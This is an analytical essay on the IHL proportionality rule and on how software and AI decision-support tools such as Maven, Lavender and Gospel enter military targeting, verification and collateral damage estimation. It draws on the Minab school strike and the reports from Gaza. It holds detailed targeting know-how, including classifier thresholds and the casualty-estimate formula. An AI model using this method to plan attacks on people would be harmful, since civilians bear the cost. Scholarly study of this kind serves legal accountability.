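# Human Judgement and Quantitative Aids in Proportionality Decisions under International Humanitarian Law

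## The proportionality rule and the decisions that lead up to it

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight it. It binds every side, whatever their reasons for going to war. IHL forbids attacks on civilians, but civilians also die in attacks on military targets such as barracks, depots and headquarters, and it does not forbid all such attacks. The proportionality rule forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates.

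Armed forces now make that judgement with considerable numerical help. Staff officers use software to predict the casualties from a given bomb, some forces set casualty limits above which a strike needs a higher officer's approval, and AI systems sort intelligence and nominate targets. Media reports cited in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe one such system, the Maven Smart System, as key to the fast pace of American targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. On 28 February 2026 US forces bombed a school at Minab in Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 dead, including 120 school children, and discusses the reports of AI use. It notes that the US Department of Defense had issued no official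 statement four and a half months after the strike.

A calculation can help or harm a decision, depending on which part of the decision it is used for. Before approving a strike, a commander has to know what the target is, who is near it, how much its loss would weaken the enemy and whether there is a less harmful way to attack it. Much of this is fact or forecast, and software can help with it. Deciding whether the remaining harm is excessive is a different kind of judgement, and how much numbers can help with it is disputed.

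In a hypothetical case, an enemy command post occupies one floor of an apartment block, and families live on the other floors. The attacking force can strike at night, when it is confident that the post is in use, but the families are at home. Or it can strike at noon with a smaller weapon, when many residents are out but the post may have moved. The night strike puts more people at risk, but the noon strike may kill a few people without any military gain.

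### What the rule forbids

*Additional Protocol I* (1977), which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and applies chiefly to wars between states, sets out the rule twice. Article 51(5)(b) bans as indiscriminate any attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths or injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, which "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that fails the same test. This second version matters for any argument about machines because it places the duty on people at the moment of decision.

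According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The proportionality rule still binds these three states. Médecins Sans Frontières' *Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* treats it as customary law (Rule 14 in the catalogue of the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC), which applies to every state and to the parties to civil wars.

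The word "expected" makes the test a forecast, so planners must assess the harm they can foresee before the attack. The actual outcome does not determine whether the strike was lawful, even if more people died than anyone had reason to predict or a usually crowded building happened to be empty. Neither article specifies whether planners facing an uncertain forecast should weigh the most likely outcome, the average over all outcomes or the worst plausible one. The word "anticipated" likewise means that the commander weighs the gain expected from the attack, and a strike that fails to achieve it is not disproportionate for that reason.

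Harm is "incidental" when it falls on civilians or civilian objects during an attack on a lawful target. Harm to enemy combatants does not count, nor does harm to civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, so in the apartment block only the families count, not the officers in the post. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law states plainly that incidental does not mean accidental. When a commander has weighed and accepted civilian deaths beforehand, they are not a mistake, even though they were not the aim.

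Whether incidental losses are "excessive" depends on the military gain, and there is no fixed ceiling. Michael Wells-Greco, in a passage quoted in JUSTICE (2025), points out that the drafters chose "excessive" over "disproportionate" and implicitly accepted that some incidental losses are unavoidable. A single death may be excessive if the gain is trivial, while many deaths may not be if the gain is very large. The treaty contains no figure or rate of exchange, and whether anyone could supply one is contested.

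The advantage must be "concrete and direct". Drawing on the ICRC's commentary, The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law reads this as a gain that is substantial and fairly close in time, which excludes benefits that are barely perceptible or would appear only in the long run. Without this limit, a commander could count winning the war as the advantage, which would outweigh any harm to civilians, and the rule would forbid nothing. A commander can therefore count silencing the command post before tomorrow's assault, but not a hope that the enemy will lose heart.

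After NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, a committee set up by the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) listed in 2000 the questions that the rule still leaves unresolved: the relative value of advantage and harm, what to include in the totals, over what time or area to measure them, and how much danger commanders must accept for their own forces in order to spare civilians. The last question could easily matter in the apartment case, if the noon strike means flying by daylight within range of air defences.

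An attack can breach the proportionality rule without being a crime under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. To commit the crime, an attacker must launch the attack intentionally, knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage anticipated. The words "clearly" and "overall" are additions to the rule, and both favour the accused. Under a note in the Court's *Elements of Crimes*, the perpetrator must have been able to foresee the overall advantage at the time, but it need not be close to the target in time or place. That fits poorly with how humanitarian lawyers read "concrete and direct". The Statute also lists this crime only for international armed conflicts, not for civil wars. An acquittal at the Court therefore would not prove that a strike was lawful.

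### Distinction and precautions

Proportionality arises only when the target is one that a force may attack at all. Under the principle of distinction, a force may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities and military objectives. Article 50 of *Additional Protocol I* requires an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a house, a school or a place of worship is not in military use.

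An apartment block stops being a civilian object when the command post moves in and becomes one again when the post leaves. At noon, the attacker must therefore apply the rule of distinction before the proportionality rule. If the post has gone, the building is not a lawful target, even if the estimate is zero casualties. The same presumption of civilian status applied to the school at Minab. If the attackers took it for a military site, they failed to verify the target properly, and any weighing of harm against advantage would have started from a false premise.

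Article 57 begins by requiring forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations. "Operations" is broader than "attacks", so the duty also applies while troops move and staffs plan. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, from a NATO-accredited research centre on cyber defence, distinguishes this duty from the additional obligations on those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and states generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances. They must choose weapons and tactics with a view to avoiding incidental harm, and in any event to minimising it. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several objectives would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians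 least.

The content of these duties implies an order, although the drafters did not number them as a sequence. Planners first establish that the target is lawful. They then look for the timing, weapon and angle of attack that would spare the most civilians. Only the harm they cannot avoid this way goes into the proportionality test, which is why some scholars and practitioners call the test a last safeguard. A strike that passes the test can still be unlawful if the force could have achieved the same thing with fewer deaths. A strike can also fail the test after every precaution if the remaining harm is excessive. A warning does not make such a strike lawful, because telling residents to leave is a separate duty and those who stay remain civilians.

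A commander who looks only at the night strike, finds the expected toll tolerable and approves it has therefore skipped the step of considering the noon strike. It is harder to say whether the law requires choosing the noon strike. The smaller weapon and the emptier building would spare people, but the post may not be there at noon. The two options therefore do not offer the same military advantage, and it is unclear which one the duty to minimise harm requires. Someone has to judge how much military certainty to give up for how much civilian safety, well before reaching the formal question of whether the expected harm is excessive.

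The test still applies after an attack is approved. Under Article 57(2)(b), the force must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm would be excessive. If surveillance shows children coming home early at half past eleven, the noon estimate is out of date, and those controlling the strike must redo the comparison.

Article 58 requires each side, to the maximum extent feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and an enemy headquarters in a block of flats is hard to reconcile with that duty. But under Article 51(8), one side's violation does not release the other from its duties towards civilians. The attacker must therefore count the families in the building in full when assessing proportionality, regardless of who put the headquarters above them.

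### The reasonable commander

Lawyers often use "reasonable commander" as shorthand for the standard of judgement, though the phrase appears in neither article on proportionality. The best-known judicial version of the standard comes from the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the trial of a Bosnian Serb general over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available information, could have expected the attack to cause excessive civilian casualties.

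The test is what a competent officer could reasonably have decided with the same information and in the same amount of time. A careless commander's sincere belief is not enough to pass it, and facts that nobody could have known at the time do not count against anyone. Two competent officers may reach different answers about the apartment block without either being unreasonable. In the *Kupreškić* judgement of 2000, which The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes, ICTY judges conceded that the articles on precautions "leave a wide margin of discretion to belligerents". They addressed this by reading such loose rules in the light of elementary considerations of humanity.

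Proportionality is judged by what was expected before the attack because the rule exists to guide people who must act on forecasts. If it were judged by results, lawfulness would depend on luck. A reckless commander would escape blame if his bomb failed to explode, and a careful one would be blamed for a freak secondary explosion. Results can still serve as evidence. The judges in *Galić* held that certain apparently disproportionate attacks may support the inference that civilians were the real target.

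A proportionality decision is judged on the information available beforehand, but the duty to verify obliges planners to seek out that information. It seems to follow that better-equipped forces are held to a higher standard. A force that could have watched the target area for a day but did not is in a weaker position than one that had no means of watching it, because more information was reasonably within its reach. For the crime of excessive incidental harm, the International Criminal Court also requires that the perpetrator made the value judgement, and it evaluates that judgement on the information available to the perpetrator at the time.

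### Where the tests fall in the targeting cycle

A commander's decision to strike relies on a good deal of staff work. A planned strike passes through a targeting cycle, in which a military sets aims, develops targets, chooses weapons, attacks and assesses the result. US joint doctrine divides the cycle into six phases, and NATO's version is very similar. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several national doctrines into four phases and stress that in practice the phases overlap and run in both directions.

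In the first phase of the American targeting cycle, the commander defines the end state and the objectives. No particular attack is being planned yet, so only the duty of constant care applies, but the objectives determine what will later count as military advantage. If the aim is to cross a river on Thursday, the value of attacking the command post depends on what the post could do to stop the crossing. In the second phase, target development and prioritisation, analysts identify the post, check the intelligence behind it and place it on a target list. The law of distinction applies mainly in this phase, as does the duty to choose, between two equivalent targets, the one whose attack would endanger civilians less.

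In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons to the target and estimate the damage to its surroundings (collateral damage estimation). The precautions on means and methods belong to this phase, so planners should consider both the night and noon options here. In the fourth phase, force assignment, the commander commits particular units to the strike. The proportionality judgement belongs mainly to this phase, because the commander now has both the estimate of harm and the account of the advantage.

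In the fifth phase, mission execution, crews and controllers confirm that the target still matches its file, give any warning that circumstances allow, and call off the attack if the facts have changed. The sixth phase, assessment, cannot change whether the strike was lawful, but it can inform later strikes. A staff that never compares the deaths it predicted with those that occurred will keep making the same errors, which is hard to reconcile with the duty of constant care.

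When a target appears without notice, people run through the same steps in minutes. In either setting, the officer who weighs harm against advantage in the fourth phase works with material from others, who have identified the target and chosen which options to present.

### Three roles for a tool

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives information or recommendations to people who formally remain the decision-makers. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish between describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (for instance, where enemy troops will move) and recommending (proposing a course of action or nominating targets). A single system may perform one or more of these functions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It operates only during a mission, whereas decision-support systems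 can be used at almost any stage of the cycle. Blanchard and Bruun judge that their use in setting overall aims is still more aspiration than practice.

In proportionality decisions, it is useful to distinguish between tools that supply facts, tools that recommend and tools that decide. A tool supplies facts when its output is a claim about the world that someone could in principle check, such as the number of mobile phones active in the apartment block at noon. Predictions belong in this category too, though a forecast of casualties is less reliable than a count of phones. A tool recommends when its output is a course of action. Software that ranks the noon strike above the night strike is making a recommendation, because the ranking depends on how the lives of the families are weighed against the chance that the post has moved. Someone set that weighting when they built or configured the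 system, perhaps without noticing. A tool decides when its output leads to the use of force with no further human choice.

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* states that IHL requires individuals to make the legal determinations, and that computer outputs may inform but must not replace them. The ICRC does not object to calculation as such, and notes that commanders in some states already use computerised casualty estimates as one source of information among others. This position is an influential institution's interpretation rather than a treaty provision, though it fits the wording of Article 57, which addresses people who plan and decide.

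The roles can be hard to separate in practice. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator orders the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself, so the same equipment can fill different roles. A recommendation can also become a decision in effect if the person who receives it approves everything. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, draw on Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023 to argue that these systems already shape how a force identifies, selects and nominates targets, and that this can exclude people from legally significant choices. Reported use is better evidence of how this could happen than of how often it does. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, extends the concern to proportionality itself, where over-reliance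 on computational models may displace judgement that depends on context.

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI includes examples of more hopeful uses, such as gathering open-source information about where civilians are or suggesting the weapon that would harm the fewest of them. But the ICRC cautions that no such tool can repair an unlawful targeting policy; it will only reproduce the policy's effects faster and on a larger scale. A less noticeable danger is that a tool may leave out options. If the software in the apartment case presents only the night strike, the commander who approves it makes the final choice without ever seeing the alternative that Article 57 obliged the staff to look for.

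## Checking that the target is lawful

Before a staff can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, it has to decide who is a fighter and who is a civilian. Killing a fighter counts as advantage and killing a civilian counts as harm, so software that flags people or buildings as targets influences the result of the weighing.

Suppose a force plans to bomb a house where a man lives with four relatives. Software has marked the man as a fighter, and the staff expects the strike to kill him and four civilians. If he is in fact a baker, the strike will kill five civilians and gain no military advantage. Even a casualty model that perfectly predicted the blast, the collapse of the walls and the number of people at home would not catch this error, because it takes the man's status as an input.

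Such errors are hard to spot in the totals. Suppose that in 100 strikes like this one, 26 of the targeted men are civilians. The staff expects 400 civilian deaths and the true figure is 426, so the estimate is only about 6% too low, but 130 of those people died in 26 strikes that had no military value. Most of the error is in the expected military advantage, which a count of civilian deaths does not measure.

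### Where a wrong target enters the process

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides target checking into legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. Wolf argues that the Article 57 duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage, because a mistake at any of them can kill civilians.

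Legal qualification means deciding whom or what the law allows a force to attack. Lawyers and commanders may do this case by case ("this bridge") or for a whole class ("active members of armed group X"). Wolf finds little sign that states want AI for this stage, so the precautions are the familiar ones of gathering evidence and applying the law correctly. The choice of class still greatly affects whom the software flags. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) explain in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that many states and commentators hold that a force may attack any member of an organised armed group, while the ICRC limits this to members with a continuous combat function. A classifier built on the wider definition will flag a group's clerks even when it works as intended, and on the ICRC's view those clerks are civilians.

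Classification means sorting particular people or objects into targets and non-targets. The first precaution is choosing how to classify them. If analysts make fewer mistakes working slowly without software than working with it, a force may have to accept the slower method, though Wolf sees no inherent reason for software to do worse.

The second precaution concerns the features the method looks for. Some features make a person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, while others are proxies that tend to accompany those features. A uniform is a strong proxy. Where fighters don't wear uniforms, a system may combine many weak proxies. Media reports about Israel mention membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address, none of which makes a person a lawful target. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten weak proxies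 in a set has a 90% chance of being a fighter, and a person who shows only nine has perhaps an 80% chance.

Someone must then choose the threshold score for flagging a person. Wolf imagines a system in which 99% of the people with a full set of features are fighters, but only half of all fighters have the full set. If the force accepts a partial match, it finds more fighters but also flags more civilians. Choosing the threshold therefore means deciding how many civilians to put at risk in order to miss fewer fighters.

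Wolf describes two ways a human operator can look for mistakes after the software has produced a name. One is to look at some of the underlying data and judge whether the result seems plausible. This depends on the operator's time, training and understanding of the system, and is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The other is to check a feature that the software did not use, which depends on how well that feature separates fighters from civilians.

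The last step is to confirm the target's identity and location. A force that has correctly classified a man as a fighter still has to establish that the person at a given address is that man. If it tracks him by his phone, it may find his brother carrying it instead. Objects can be misidentified too. In 1999 NATO aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building. Precautions include requiring a closer match between a face and a stored image, or a second sign of identity besides the phone.

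The law requires only feasible precautions, not every precaution that is technically possible. Wolf reads "feasible" to mean that a force must take a measure when the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Suppose an extra check causes a delay but halves the number of civilians wrongly flagged as targets. If two in every ten flagged people are civilians, the check spares 100 civilians per 1,000 people flagged. If only one in 100 is a civilian, it spares five, and the same delay may no longer be justified. A force can make this comparison only if it has measured the error rate, and Wolf considers that measurement itself a precaution.

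### What an error rate means

Wolf uses "rate of false positives" in two senses: the share of civilians whom the system wrongly flags, and the share of flagged people who are civilians. The two can differ greatly, as an invented example shows.

A territory has 1,000,000 inhabitants, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A classifier correctly flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians.

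| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Civilians | 9,700 | 960,300 | 970,000 |
| Total | 36,700 | 963,300 | 1,000,000 |

The system flags 36,700 people, of whom 9,700 are civilians. A seller could truthfully say that it classifies 99% of civilians correctly, but an officer looking at a flagged name needs to know the chance that the person is a civilian, which is about 26%.

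The cause is the base rate, the proportion of fighters in the population. Civilians outnumber fighters by more than thirty to one, so even a small error rate among civilians puts many of them on the list. If the territory had only 3,000 fighters, the same classifier would flag 2,700 fighters and 9,970 civilians, and 79% of the list would be civilian. A test in one district is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the list would be in a district where fighters are rarer. To bring the civilian share below 4% in the original territory, the developers would have to cut the error rate among civilians from 1% to 0.1%.

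### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants, comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the article, Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a listed man reached his home, where the air force could then bomb him. Wolf notes that striking people at home seems to maximise harm to others, which raises a separate question under the duty to minimise that harm.

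Abraham's sources said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people at one stage, a figure that includes people whether or not they were attacked. They also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved wide use of the system. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

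The reported 10% error is the share of people flagged by Lavender who were wrongly flagged. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly flagged. The same errors look much smaller as a share of the population of about 2.3 million, at fewer than two in every thousand people. The sample also tested affiliation with Hamas, which in the ICRC's view is not enough to make a person a lawful target.

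Checking the target's sex was a weak safeguard. It removed women whom the software had flagged by mistake, because the army knew of no female operatives, but it could not protect a male civilian flagged by mistake. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. A fuller review of ten minutes each would take nearly 6,200 hours, or more than five weeks of eight-hour days for twenty analysts. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), written for the Norwegian Refugee Council, describes a general problem in which AI-assisted systems produce targets faster than people can validate them.

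Gospel, a related system, marks buildings and other structures. The army has acknowledged using it and said that it gives analysts recommendations so that they can produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army's AI-supported targeting directorate produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting, whereas analysts had previously produced 50 a year in Gaza. The reported error rate and review time are for Lavender and cannot be assumed to apply to Gospel. But wrongly marking a building affects the later proportionality assessment in a similar way, because a family home is treated as a military objective and its destruction counts as a military advantage.

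The Israeli army disputes the article, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Wolf also reports an Israeli argument that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which officers verify targets as they would without AI. If analysts built an independent case against each person before a strike, Lavender's mistakes would have mattered much less. The dispute is thus mainly about what checks took place after Lavender flagged someone and before the strike. Abraham's sources had direct experience, but outsiders cannot check how typical it was, and the army's general description of its procedures does not show how officers followed them under pressure. Wolf calls the report's factual basis debated and uses the report only to illustrate how such systems might work.

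### How certain an attacker must be

Whether a 26% chance of error is too high depends on how much doubt the law allows. Read literally, the presumption of civilian status in Article 50 would rule out almost every attack on someone not in uniform. Schmitt and Schauss point out that states have never fought that way and that the treaty's drafters did not settle how much doubt is needed to trigger the presumption. The British military manual sets the threshold at "substantial doubt" and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq had to have "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. For counter-terrorism strikes outside active war zones, US policy in 2013 required "near certainty", which Schmitt and Schauss regard as a policy choice that went beyond what the law requires.

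Their own view is that there is no fixed threshold. The more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the law accepts. They express the idea as an inequality:

V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm)

V(effect) is the value of the attack's intended effect, and V(harm) is the value of the civilian life or object lost if the attacker has misidentified the target. P(effect) is the product of the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the strike kills or destroys the target, and the degree to which losing the target would bring about the intended effect. P(harm) is the chance that the identification is wrong multiplied by the chance that the strike kills the person or destroys the object. An attack on an insurgent leader scores lower if a deputy can take over the same day, because the leader's death would then do little to disrupt the group. The calculation excludes harm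 to bystanders, which the proportionality test covers.

When the target is a person, the chance that the attack kills them is normally the same whether they are a fighter or a civilian, so it cancels out of the inequality. Suppose also that killing a fighter would certainly bring about the desired effect. A flagged person in the invented territory is 2.8 times as likely to be a fighter as a civilian, so the attack satisfies the inequality if the harm of killing a civilian is worth less than 2.8 times the effect. If the effect is worth ten times the harm, the attack satisfies the inequality whenever the chance that the person is a fighter exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. On its own, the inequality would then permit an attack on someone who is probably a civilian.

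Schmitt and Schauss would not accept such a mechanical use. They say that nobody can put exact numbers on these values, call their thoughts tentative and offer the formula only as a way of thinking. They also accept that speculation can never justify an attack. But they say that a highly valuable target may warrant an attack despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification", and they do not specify how great that likelihood may be. This is hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status, which would mean little if a valuable enough target could outweigh it.

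Schmitt and Schauss also discuss Adil Haque, who sets a firmer minimum. He holds that an attacker must reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target, on reliable evidence that clearly outweighs contrary evidence. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises steeply as the target's military value falls, because Haque considers it worse to kill an innocent person than to spare a dangerous one by mistake. Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings moral philosophy into the law. Geoffrey Corn, whom they also discuss, borrows the graded standards of American search-and-seizure law. He would require only reasonable suspicion to attack enemy military personnel and equipment, probable cause for objects normally in civilian use, and a preponderance of evidence for civilians thought to be taking part in the fighting.

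Haque's minimum seems closer to the treaty's wording, though Schmitt and Schauss may describe more accurately how armed forces behave. Both theories require more certainty for attacking a junior fighter than for attacking a leader. This matters for software because a single cut-off score for everyone ignores that difference. According to Abraham's article, Lavender listed suspected operatives of every rank, including the most junior. Neither theory would easily justify bombing a junior operative if the only check beforehand took 20 seconds.

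### The school at Minab

The American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab shows how an error in a record can pass through a whole targeting process. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, which had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound.

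That investigation puts the toll at more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, but there is no agreed final count. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, reports an April count by the Minab prosecutor of 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a pregnant teacher's unborn child. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives Iranian state media's figure of 168 people, most of them children. CNN's Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, attributes a toll of 168 children to the same media, which looks like a confusion of the total with the number of children.

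The school was easy to recognise in commercial satellite images. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, that shows people in front of the walled-off building. According to the Los Angeles Times, an American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

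In Wolf's terms, this was a failure of classification. A Revolutionary Guard base is a lawful target, and according to AP, the school building was the intended point of impact. The missiles hit where they were aimed, so greater precision would not have saved anyone. Nobody has published a pre-strike casualty estimate. If the staff made one from the database entry, they would have counted the people inside as military personnel.

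The United States has given no full official explanation. President Trump first suggested Iran was to blame, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. The Pentagon says its investigation continues, although officials told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times reported in October that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

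In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It held that the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The US government rejects the findings, according to AP. The mission also said that the Americans had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Bloomberg's account does not mention a commander, and the unpublished report may be the only document that can explain the difference.

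AI's role is only partly clear. The officials told Bloomberg that the outdated entry went into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and that the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. The officials blamed over-reliance on the software and said some personnel had expected it to flag stale intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence of a software fault.

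These accounts do not establish that an algorithm chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the Senate that humans, not AI, make lethal decisions. Hegseth's statement is compatible with everything the officials described, since a person can approve a target without checking whether the database entry is correct. It is also unknown whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. The entry was wrong before Maven received it, and staff working on paper could have copied the same error.

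The Pentagon had also removed another safeguard. The Los Angeles Times reports that it had cut its civilian-harm specialists by about 90%, leaving one of ten at the command that carried out the strike, and that no specialist reviewed the site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and included mapping the civilians around a target. Officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

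A check against recent imagery seems to have been feasible. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 170 hours, or roughly one day for twenty analysts, and the planners knew what time pressure they faced because their own side had chosen the date of the attack. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. American planners will now find it harder to argue that such a check is impracticable.

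## Estimating the harm to civilians

Once a staff has verified that the command post in the apartment block is a lawful target, it has to predict what an attack would do to the families on the other floors. Some forces use a standard procedure called collateral damage estimation. Because the proportionality rule concerns the harm an attacker expects, the estimate may also be the best evidence of what the attacker expected.

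The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American procedure. The 2009 edition includes the worksheet that analysts fill in. The trade publication Defense Daily reports that commands now use a later, classified edition, so some details may have changed. France has its own method, which its joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents as a decision-support tool and not a restrictive framework.

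### How the American method works

The instruction starts from five questions. Has the staff positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare them and still achieve the military objective? If not, how many civilian casualties will there be? Are those casualties excessive, and must a higher commander decide? Calculation helps mainly with the second, third and fourth questions.

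Analysts work through up to five levels. At each one they draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilian objects inside it.

| Level | What the analysts do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Check the target's identity and use, and search the widest hazard area for anything protected |
| 2 | Repeat the search for precision-guided weapons as a class |
| 3 | Repeat it for the particular weapon |
| 4 | Restrict how the force uses the weapon, and take account of how nearby buildings are constructed |
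| 5 | Estimate casualties |

If the hazard area is clear, the analysts rate the strike "low" and normally stop there. Otherwise, they go on to the next level. A strike rated low at level 3 therefore never receives a casualty figure.

To find protected objects, analysts rely partly on no-strike lists, which record places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. These lists depend on the accuracy of the underlying database, so a school recorded there as a military base, as happened at Minab, would not be listed.

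At the first three levels, "low" means that an unprotected person standing in the open, outside the hazard area, has less than a 10% chance of being seriously wounded. If thirty people stood just beyond the edge, close to three could be seriously wounded on average. The Joint Chiefs round the distances up to be cautious.

At level 5 the analysts multiply four quantities:

casualties = (floor area ÷ 1,000) × share affected × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

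The number of people comes from a table that lists buildings by use, with separate figures for day, night and special events. Each regional command fills in the table for its own area, and analysts replace the standard figure if they have better intelligence. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on whether people are indoors and how close they are to the explosion. The factor is 1 for a building with both military and civilian uses, such as the apartment block.

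Suppose the block has 12,000 square feet of floor space. The night strike would affect 25% of it, and apartments in the area hold four people per 1,000 square feet at night. The estimate is 12 × 0.25 × 4 × 1 = 12 casualties. The smaller weapon at noon would affect 10%, and the daytime density is 2.5 people, so the estimate is 3. (All these figures are invented.)

These numbers are estimates made without counting the residents. If the families have taken in displaced relatives and the true density at night is eight, the night strike would cause 24 casualties. If the whole building collapses, all 48 people in the table's estimate are at risk. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study for the American research organisation CNA (Center for Naval Analyses), Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out that war can greatly disrupt the ordinary patterns of life on which such models depend.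 In some confirmed incidents, families were hiding amid heavy fighting in buildings where troops believed there were no civilians.

The Joint Chiefs call the estimates "perishable" and say that nobody should portray a level 5 result as a precise "casualty count". But the worksheet gives the commander a single total for each time of day, with no range. The Joint Chiefs also say that the method does not change anyone's legal duties. Its result, whether low or high, does not determine whether a strike is lawful.

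### What the figure leaves out

The estimate excludes people passing through, such as pedestrians and drivers, unless planners can predict their presence, as with rush-hour traffic or a football match. It also excludes secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off ammunition stored inside the target, because analysts cannot predict them consistently. It assumes the weapon will work as designed.

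The worksheet counts injuries but does not separate them from deaths. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked in 2009 how many civilians would be "injured or killed", and the analysts enter one total. Twelve casualties could mean twelve deaths, or two deaths and ten broken arms, and a commander would presumably want to know which.

The estimate also omits most later effects. Specialist agencies model toxic clouds, floods and contaminated groundwater, and the analysts add the resulting casualties to the total. But the worksheet has no line for people who die because a strike has cut off their electricity or water or closed their hospital. For example, power lines that serve civilians are protected objects under the instruction, and analysts must look for ways to avoid damaging them. If damage is unavoidable and nothing else civilian is at risk, the strike is still rated low.

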